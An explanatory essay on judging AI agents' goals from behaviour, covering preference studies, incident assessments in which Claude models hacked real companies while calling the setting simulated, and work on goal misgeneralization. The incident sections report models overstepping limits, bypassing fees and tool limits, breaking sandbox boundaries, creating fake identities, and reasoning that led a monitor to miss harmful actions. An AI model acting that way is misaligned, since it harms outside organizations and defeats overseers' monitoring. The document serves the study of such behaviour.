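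More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. As with GARP, coherence alone doesn't show that the preferences match the stated objective, and some of these preferences plainly conflict with being helpful. Wang and colleagues also found that training objectives didn't explain many of them, so an observer can't infer a model's preferences just from what its developers say they rewarded.

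*Value Leakage* (2026) measured effort directly by telling models to send a small amount of bitcoin to various recipients and counting how many times each model tried. All the models tried harder for some recipients than for others. Ability is an unlikely explanation because the amount and the tools were the same each time, so the test didn't need to measure ability separately. The models also rated how much they liked the idea of a donation to each recipient. These ratings correlated with the number of attempts at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude and Gemini tried most often when they could choose the recipient, even though the recipients they chose were also among those the researchers had assigned.

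A model's stated preferences therefore help predict how long it will persist, but they may be much less useful for predicting how well it will work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes an experiment by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did a task. A model that dislikes its instructions may be more likely to refuse openly or give up early than to do the work badly, so an observer who compares only task scores could miss its reluctance.

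## Reading motives from the records of AI incidents

Researchers who measure effort or consistency in the laboratory choose the task and can repeat it. When an AI system does harm that nobody planned, investigators start with a record of what it did and wrote, and have to work out what it was trying to do.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four such records. Anthropic had tested its Claude models by asking them to break into fictional targets and find a hidden piece of information. It told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet, and the models broke into real systems.

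| Model | What it did | How it described the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a company's database | A simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organization's system, then stopped | A replica of the internet, until it recognized a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took and deleted data from a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | A real company taking part in the exercise |
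| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outsider's machine after trying to abort the task | Part of the exercise |

The models may have been mistaken about where they were, understood the danger but pursued the task recklessly, or had a hidden aim.

### An honest mistake

On July 30, Anthropic reported three of the incidents and treated them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. This was a reasonable first guess, since Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation and many of their training tasks are simulations. By September, the company thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

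The assessors tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that it was acting on a real system. They took each result that the model's tools had returned during the incident and showed it, on its own, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgment about only about 1% of them in its reasoning during the incident. Some of this gap is defensible because the copies had not seen the instructions. An agent that expects a realistic simulation should treat a realistic website as weaker evidence of a real system.

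The change in Mythos 5's answers is harder to defend. The assessors paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. That share fell as signs of the real internet accumulated, and was near zero when it published the software. Those signs should have made an unbiased reasoner acknowledge the possibility more often.

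Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, but found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The research model showed a milder form. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and reached the wrong answer, and it did the same in 75% of reruns. When asked afterwards whether it had been biased, it at least partly agreed every time.

### Editing the record and running it again

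If a model is attacking real systems only because it thinks they are fake, evidence that they are real should stop it. The assessors tested this by editing the records, restarting the models from the edited point and watching what they did next.

| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the systems were real | Said they might be real in 88% of runs instead of 11%, but went ahead about as often as before (45%) |
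| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the system was real | Never took its original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of runs |
| Research model | Replaced the real company's name with a fictional one | Stopped in no runs instead of 5.5% |
| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the setting was real | Stopped in every run |
| Opus 4.7 | Added signs that the company was real | Acted on its systems in 67% of runs instead of 69% |
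| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Acted in 23% of runs, almost always just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an instruction forbidding access | Never acted |

Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, so its mistake was about permission. When the assessors asked whether it was authorized, it said yes in 75% of answers, but when they asked who had authorized it, it always conceded that nobody had. It raised the question of authorization without being asked in only 1.5% of reruns. The model seems to have sincerely believed it had permission but made almost no effort to check, and Anthropic counts acting on that belief as reckless.

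Mythos 5 is a harder case because it continued when it was unsure whether the systems were real and stopped when it was certain they were. Suppose that finishing the exercise has value V to an agent, that harming a real organization has disvalue H, and that the agent gives probability p to the systems being real. It should go ahead when V is greater than pH. Stopping when p is close to 1 implies that H is larger than V. Going ahead at p = 10%, a figure that Mythos 5 sometimes gave, implies that H is less than 10V. An agent with those values would avoid certain harm but accept a one in ten chance of attacking a real company to finish a test, which most people would call reckless.

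But the calculation works only if 10% was its real belief. When the assessors asked Mythos 5 why it was continuing despite such a risk, in 56% of cases it retreated to saying that the setting was certainly simulated. It stopped or did less in only 7%. At p = 1%, going ahead is consistent with an H of up to 100V. The observer therefore can't tell how much of the behavior came from caring too little about harm and how much from a convenient belief. This is another instance of the planner problem, because the biased belief is part of the planner and the indifference to harm is part of the goal.

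Part of the behavior may not have come from either. When the assessors reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since then. Its own recent activity seems to have made it more likely to continue.

### Looking for a hidden aim

A model with a hidden aim might do things that its assigned task doesn't require. Anthropic elsewhere describes models that acted on their own motives against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. The assessors found nothing like this in the four incidents. The models kept working on the assigned exercise, did not coordinate with other agents and never tried to hide what they had done.

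The models' lack of concealment is weaker evidence than it sounds. Anthropic had asked them to break into computers, so an agent that wanted to do so for its own reasons would have had little to hide. Their willingness to quit is more informative, because an agent using the exercise as cover for something else would have had a reason to continue. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task eight times, but the command didn't work. In reruns where the research model could give up without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding that its original target was gone.

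Other evidence weakly suggests hidden doubts. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the assessors described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise. This is a bit like the hidden camera in the maze, although a promise of privacy may simply prompt a confession. The assessors also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its setting simulated, the tool's output indicated that the setting was real. Such tools can produce false statements, and Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive.

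A model's written reasoning can mislead an observer even if the model doesn't mean it to. An automatic monitor that read the whole Mythos 5 record flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, apparently because the talk of simulation led it to classify the actions as harmless. When the assessors removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Anthropic is most confident that the models behaved recklessly and reasoned with a bias, and that this was a more severe form of problems it had seen before. It is much less sure what the models believed. Its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give a model's account of itself.

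A separate case in Britain complicates the finding about concealment. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a security challenge 122 times with several models, this time deliberately giving them internet access. In 10 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of these were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, which leaves one among the other models' 79 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the actions included creating fake online identities. The institute was not yet sure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. The Record quotes the institute as seeing signs of "potentially deceptive behaviors" but urging caution because its own test design had partly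 enabled them. Deceiving the testers would be much stronger evidence of another aim than deceiving a target, which can serve the assigned task.

### Working around a restriction

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers milder behavior on real websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and evaded the limits of its own web-reading tool. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behavior significantly less severe than the security incidents.

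Whether the agent pursued the stated objective too hard or departed from it depends on what the objective includes. If a user asks for data and the agent bypasses a fee to get it, the agent has achieved the objective as worded, and a task score would count this as a success. But the user presumably wanted the agent to use permitted means. If the objective includes that condition, the agent abandoned part of it to achieve the rest. The most natural reading of the October cases is that Claude pursued the literal request and gave too little weight to limits that nobody had stated or that it encountered during the task.

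The models could also more plausibly have misunderstood their limits in the September cases, because none of the instructions specified which systems were off limits. An agent that works around a restriction, as in the October cases, has usually noticed it. The October cases may therefore be clearer evidence of disregard for limits, even though they did far less damage.

Investigators can learn more about an agent's motives by giving it a task that is impossible within the rules and checking whether it stops. In Anthropic's simulated coding tasks of this kind, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary of its isolated environment in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Mythos 5.1 was the most capable of the three, so a model can be very good at completing tasks without being willing to break out of its environment.

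Some cases don't easily fit either description. Claude may have submitted the sensitive form in a misguided attempt to finish a task, or it may have mistaken a real form for a practice one. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because Anthropic withheld details of the October cases to protect the organizations involved.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, avoids forcing such cases into one category. Its June progress report plots incidents by overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended limits, and separately by deceptiveness. Getting around a fee therefore counts as overreach whether or not the agent was trying to help. Deciding whether the agent did so knowingly still requires a judgment about what it believed.

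### Low risk for the wrong reason

Anthropic claims more broadly that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that this is correct. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

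A model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe in this respect whatever its goals are, so an argument from limited capability doesn't require knowing them. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and inferring their motives gets no easier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

The doubt about detection matters because a reassuring result from an insensitive test is weak evidence. Suppose an assessment would find nothing alarming 90% of the time if a model had no dangerous aims, and 60% of the time if it had some. A clean result would then multiply the odds that the model has no dangerous aims by only 1.5. METR's researchers didn't quantify this, but examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public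 evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues also had limited access, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. METR also saw extensive other private data for a November review of the section on automated research, and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

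### What a case report is worth

Unlike most laboratory studies, these incidents had real stakes. In Anthropic's later simulations of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. In every such run it described the infrastructure or the people as fake, and it was right. These runs therefore can't show whether the model behaves badly only when it correctly spots a simulation, which would be much less worrying, or uses simulation as an excuse. The real incidents show that Mythos 5 could also conclude that a situation was fake when it was real.

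A single record can still mislead. The research model recognized a real company and stopped, which was what Anthropic most wanted to see, according to the July report quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*. But in reruns from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further ten actions, it would have had about even odds of stopping within 120 actions, but if its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely.

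Case reports are also poor evidence of how common a behavior is. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. That rate is a poor guide to what a model does when its task is impossible and it has internet access, because few runs combined those conditions. The search also missed the fourth incident, which the company found while assembling records for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as severe. This search would probably have caught an incident that left obvious traces, but it might have missed one in which a model's reasoning made its actions look harmless, as the monitor's failure with Mythos 5 shows.

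Anthropic was also judging its own product and choosing what to publish, and it has an interest in concluding that a model was confused or overzealous rather than hostile. But its published reading became harsher over time, and it released the full Mythos 5 record so that others could check the analysis. It could also examine evidence that outsiders don't have, and found that leaving some alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training had probably contributed to the problem. That admission is more credible than a reassurance would be, because a company gains little by inventing such a mistake.

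Outside investigators could reduce the remaining doubt. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to the records and its employees for an independent investigation of the four incidents. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR's staff have close social ties to AI companies and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. Independence alone would not be enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether good results on companies' tests mean only that training taught the models to pass them.

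## Judging agents unlike any seen before

Investigators interpret the record of an AI incident using what they learned from earlier agents, most of them human. An automated monitor similarly relies on the examples its developers trained it on. Both become less reliable under distribution shift, when what they have to judge differs from what they learned from. A familiar agent may be facing new circumstances, or the agent itself may be of a new kind, so that the observer doesn't know what habits, abilities and mistakes to expect.

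### A familiar agent in new circumstances

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer who has watched an agent in one environment can predict its choices in another. They show that even an observer who knows exactly what the agent wants can fail, because the agent's choices also depend on what it expects to happen.

Their example is a medical AI that tries to cure as many patients as possible with one of two treatments, A and B. Whether a treatment works depends on the patient's blood pressure and on traits that nobody can observe. There are five equally common types of patient, and types 1 and 4 naturally have a blood pressure we can call the target level. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works at each blood pressure. Its owners now want to use it on patients who take a second drug that holds their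 blood pressure at the target level. The table shows which treatments would work under two internal models the AI might have.

| Patient type | Natural blood pressure | Works without the drug (both models) | Works with the drug (model 1) | Works with the drug (model 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target | B | B | B |
| 2 | Other | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Other | A | B | A |
| 4 | Target | Both | Both | Both |
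| 5 | Other | Neither | B | A |

Without the drug, A cures 40% of patients and B cures 60% under both models, so the AI chooses B whichever model it has. With the drug, A cures 20% and B cures 80% under model 1, so the AI would choose B. Under model 2, A cures 80% and B cures 40%, so it would choose A. The models differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, which the AI has never seen at the target level, so no one can tell from its past behavior which model it has.

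If B is really the better treatment for patients on the drug and the AI gives them A, it may just have guessed wrong about something it never had a chance to learn. An observer might still conclude that it isn't really pursuing its stated objective of curing them.

### When an observer can still rule something out

According to the main theorem of Bellot and colleagues, the observer can be sure that the agent won't make a certain choice exactly when the most that choice could achieve is less than the least that some other choice would achieve. In the medical example, B cures both types of patient who naturally have the target level, which is 40% of all patients. It might cure none of the other 60% at that level, or all of them, so the AI could expect B to cure anywhere from 40% to 100%. By the same reasoning, it could expect A to cure between 20% and 80%. These ranges overlap, so the AI might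 choose either treatment.

Suppose instead that 70% of patients naturally had the target level and that the treatments worked as well on them as before. B would then cure at least 70% of all patients, and A would cure at most 65% (35% plus all of the unseen 30%), so the observer could be sure the AI would not choose A. If half or fewer of the patients had the target level, the observer could never rule out either treatment, however much better one worked in those patients.

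The theorem assumes the AI is right about what each treatment does in the original environment and always picks the one it expects to work best. It also assumes the observer has seen the results of both treatments and knows what the AI is trying to maximize. Bellot and colleagues relax these assumptions one at a time and calculate how much worse than A the AI might judge B to be.

| What the observer assumes | Largest possible shortfall of B |
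|---|---|
| All of the above | 40 percentage points |
| The AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | 55 |
| The AI has its own idea of health, which agrees at least 90% of the time when the official measure says a patient is healthy | 64 |
| The AI has its own idea of health, and nothing is known about how it relates to the official measure | 100 |

The last row applies to an observer who has no idea whether the stated objective is the real one. Such an observer can't use the AI's record to predict what it will do for patients on the drug. The record is equally useless if the AI knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how.

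This kind of test cannot check some stated objectives, even in familiar circumstances. For example, an AI might say that it treats two groups fairly, meaning that it would expect the same result for a person if they had belonged to the other group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behavior is consistent with the AI believing that its decisions are perfectly fair in this sense.

### Agents that learned a different goal

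The medical AI had a known goal and uncertain beliefs, but a trained agent may also have learned the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization when the agent remains capable in new circumstances but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The maze agent that ran to the corner and ignored the cheese was an early example. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes several others.

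In the video game CoinRun, the agent had to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. They then made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was trying to reach the wall or just to move right. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. But the part of the agent that estimates how well things are going gave its highest ratings to positions beside the wall. An observer who predicted the agent's behavior from these internal ratings would have been wrong.

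In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Arghal and colleagues suspected something similar of the language model that picked up useless keys.

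Langosco and colleagues used the comparison between agents and devices to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of ability. On a small grid, an agent that went efficiently to the wrong square was over 99.9% likely to be goal-directed. One that had memorized a route and moved randomly when it started somewhere else was only 7% likely to be goal-directed.

Varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The adversarial training that Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend also helped in their tests, though it did not always produce the policy their theory calls for.

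An observer would benefit more from knowing in advance which wrong goal an agent will have. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze. Most agents trained on one object and then on another. Brown and Young then let each agent choose between every possible pair of 24 objects, including some with colors and shapes it had never seen.

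These choices were mostly consistent with one another, though nothing in the training required them to be. If an agent with coherent preferences picks a cross over a ring 73% of the time and a ring over a plus sign 73% of the time, it should pick the cross over the plus sign about 88% of the time. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score on this principle. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents had therefore acquired fairly stable preferences about things outside their training.

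Those preferences also depended on the agents' history, since agents trained on a second goal kept some preference for the features of their first. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training alone, and a version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also worked for agents with two. A record of how an agent was trained can therefore provide evidence that is missing from its behavior during training.

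The details of these agents' behavior are hard to guess, even though the agents were small, shared a single design and ran in simple mazes. Brown and Young's agents usually chose objects more by shape than by color. But an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

An agent's wrong goal can also be to appear to pursue the stated objective. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an AI trained to be honest using an evaluator's judgments of its answers. Even if every judgment during training is correct, the AI may learn to give the answers it predicts the evaluator will approve of. These answers will match an honest AI's until the evaluator makes a mistake.

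### Observers that learn from examples

Most methods in earlier sections start with a model of how agents turn goals into actions, and a wrong model can lead to inferring the wrong goal. Another approach is to have a machine learn what agents are like from the behavior of many of them. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict what an agent would do next in a new maze from a few of its past moves.

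Their simplest agents ignored the maze and chose among five actions (the four directions and staying put) with fixed probabilities. In a predictable species, each agent nearly always did the same thing. In an erratic species, agents spread their choices more evenly. If an agent has taken an action k times in n moves, the best estimate of the probability that it will do so again is

(k + α) / (n + 5α),

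where α is 0.01 for the predictable species and 3 for the erratic one. The network's predictions came close to this ideal. The table gives the ideal probability that the next move will be to the left, for observers with different experience.

| Moves seen so far | Knows only predictable agents | Knows only erratic agents | Knows both, equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 96% | 25% | 61% |
| Left, left | 98% | 29% | 84% |
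| Left, right | 49% | 24% | 25% |

The last row shows how an observer can misjudge an unfamiliar kind of agent. The observer who knows only predictable agents expects the agent to go left or right again, and gives each of the other three actions a probability of about 0.5%. An agent that chooses evenly among the five would take one of those three 60% of the time. An observer who knows both species quickly recognizes the erratic one, but is less confident than the first observer when predicting a predictable agent from a single move.

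Rabinowitz and colleagues confirmed that their network's predictions were best for the species it had trained on. They then gave it more complicated agents that were looking for a favorite object. Some were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The network learned to tell these three kinds apart. It also found a division the researchers hadn't known about, between agents that followed walls on the left and agents that followed walls on the right.

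The network could also predict behavior in some new circumstances. In one test, the objects sometimes changed places while the agent couldn't see them. The network correctly predicted that the agent would head back to where it had last seen its favorite object, even when no objects had changed places during training. But the agents in this test were new individuals of familiar kinds, so the result isn't evidence that the network could predict the behavior of a new kind of agent.

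### A classifier that learned the wrong thing

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) trains classifiers to judge whether a policy is goal-directed at all. In the basic version, half the example policies are random, and each of the others is a good policy for a randomly generated reward function. If the classifier gives a new policy a probability P of belonging to the second group, its goal-directedness is P/(1 − P). A policy with P = 0.9 scores 9, so it is nine times as likely to arise from pursuing some reward as from chance.

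The classifiers learned to sort policies similar to their training examples, including policies for a game in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. Xu and Rivera then tested them on policies from outside the training set. They took policies for taxis that had learned the game and changed 70 to 80 choices in each so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The ratings stayed about the same. The ratings also did not change when they replaced every action with a different one but kept the taxi still wherever it had previously stayed still.

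A taxi with all its moves scrambled is not trying to deliver anyone, so the classifiers were probably detecting something other than goals. Xu and Rivera suspect they were detecting how often the taxi stays in one place. In the training examples, policies that pursued a reward differed from random ones in this, so the classifiers could do well without detecting goals. The classifiers had the same problem as the agent that learned to move right instead of getting the coin.

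Xu and Rivera call these tests inconclusive. They had more success with the language model Llama 2, where a classifier learned to tell from a model's internal activity whether it had been trained with feedback on every word or only on a few. The classifier still worked when the model had trained on a different set of mathematics problems. But they did not show that it would work on a different kind of model, and sparse feedback is only a proxy for having a goal.

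### How people misjudge language models

People form their expectations of agents mostly from experience with other people. Someone who can do calculus can nearly always do arithmetic, so a mathematician who gets a simple sum wrong was probably not paying attention. Language models don't always follow this pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 guesses about where a model would succeed. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate.

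Some of the guesses were badly wrong. In three cases, people who saw Llama 2 70B answer one question correctly became more confident that it would get another right, but it got the second one wrong. It answered a question about consumer spending correctly and then failed a short arithmetic problem. It correctly tracked which positions soccer players had swapped but failed an almost identical question. It correctly stated what Hume thought morality was based on but failed to identify which of two acts was clearly wrong.

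Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well their results matched people's expectations, with 1 being a perfect match. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.57, for someone willing to rely on a model that is more likely right than wrong, but lowest, at 0.379, for someone who needs to be 99% sure. The best score at the 99% level was only 0.392, so this is weak evidence that more capable models mislead cautious people more. The scores also relied on a small language model to imitate people's guesses. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier. Current models would get most of these questions right, but they may still fail where people don't expect it.

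Wrong expectations about ability lead to wrong conclusions about effort. Suppose an observer assumes that any agent able to solve hard problems will get an easy one right 98% of the time if it tries and 50% of the time if it doesn't. A wrong answer then multiplies the observer's odds that the agent wasn't trying by 0.5/0.02, or 25. If the agent actually gets easy problems right only 70% of the time when it tries, the correct multiplier is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7.

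### Learning what is normal for one agent

An observer can reduce such errors by comparing an agent with its own past behavior instead of with agents in general. People already do this when they watch others move. They expect others to move efficiently, but everyone has habits that waste some effort. *Beyond rationality* (Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger, 2020) found that people quickly learn an individual's peculiar way of moving and disregard it when they work out the person's goal. Whether people saw a purpose in an unnecessary movement depended on how efficient it was for that individual, not on how efficient the path was overall.

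If a colleague always takes the long way to the kitchen, another detour is little evidence of what they want today. For the same reason, it makes sense to test a language model's abilities before judging its effort.

A baseline is only useful if the agent's goal wasn't already in doubt when the observer recorded the baseline. If an agent has neglected its stated objective from the start, continued neglect will look normal. An agent can also create a misleading baseline on purpose. A state that holds military exercises on its border every spring teaches its neighbor to ignore them, which would help the state if it later planned an attack. And normal behavior in one setting may be a poor guide to behavior in another, as the medical AI showed.

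### Changing the environment

The observer can sometimes create the new circumstances in advance and watch what the agent does. Suppose the medical AI has to give everyone the same treatment, and the experimenter tells it what share of patients take the second drug. Under model 1, B is better whatever the share, but under model 2, A becomes better once the share passes one third. An AI that switches from B to A at one third must expect A's cure rate among patients on the second drug to be 40 percentage points higher than B's, because that offsets B's 20-point lead among the two thirds who don't take it.

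*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a general version of this method, based on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. If an agent responds nearly optimally to every local change in its environment, an observer can approximately reconstruct its beliefs about cause and effect from its choices. If its responses are optimal, the reconstruction is exact for everything that affects its goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends a related result to agents that can't see everything or that act partly at random, although randomness makes the reconstruction less accurate.

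These methods require a competent agent. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if the agent isn't competent at some goals, the observer may reconstruct a false picture of the world in which the agent's behavior looks competent. For example, if an agent driving a taxi keeps entering a dead end, an observer might conclude that it believes there is a road there, when it just drives badly.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that the theorem by Richens and Everitt also takes the agent's goal as given, but the goal is what someone checking a stated objective wants to find out. In the drug trial, an AI that secretly preferred to sell A might also switch at one third, if the extra profit happened to offset B's higher success rate at that point. The experimenter would need further trials in which profit and cures varied separately.

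An observer can still learn more by watching an agent in several environments than in one. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent has learned how the environments work, watching it in additional altered ones narrows what it might do in the next. But some circumstances are too dangerous or expensive to create, and an agent that recognizes an experiment may behave differently in it.

### Allowing for more kinds of agent

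An observer can also consider more explanations from the start. The network trained on both predictable and erratic agents did this and could handle either kind. But it needed examples of each, and no one can collect examples of a kind of agent that doesn't exist yet.

One solution is to include a catch-all explanation, "something else", that gives every action the same probability. It predicts poorly, so it does well only when all the specific explanations do worse. Suppose an agent makes ten moves, each in one of four directions, and the best specific explanation gives each actual move a probability of 0.1. "Something else" gives each one 0.25, so the whole sequence is about 9,500 (2.5¹⁰) times more likely under it. Even an observer who gave "something else" a prior probability of one in a thousand should now prefer it to the best specific explanation. Including it would have prevented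 Orseau and colleagues' method from attributing random moves to a device.

An observer who prefers "something else" has reason to stop trusting the usual explanations, but still doesn't know what the agent wants. The "something else" option also fails to detect a new kind of agent that behaves like a familiar one. If an AI system with unfamiliar goals imitates a helpful assistant closely enough, the explanation "helpful assistant" will keep predicting its actions well, and "something else" will look less likely after each action.
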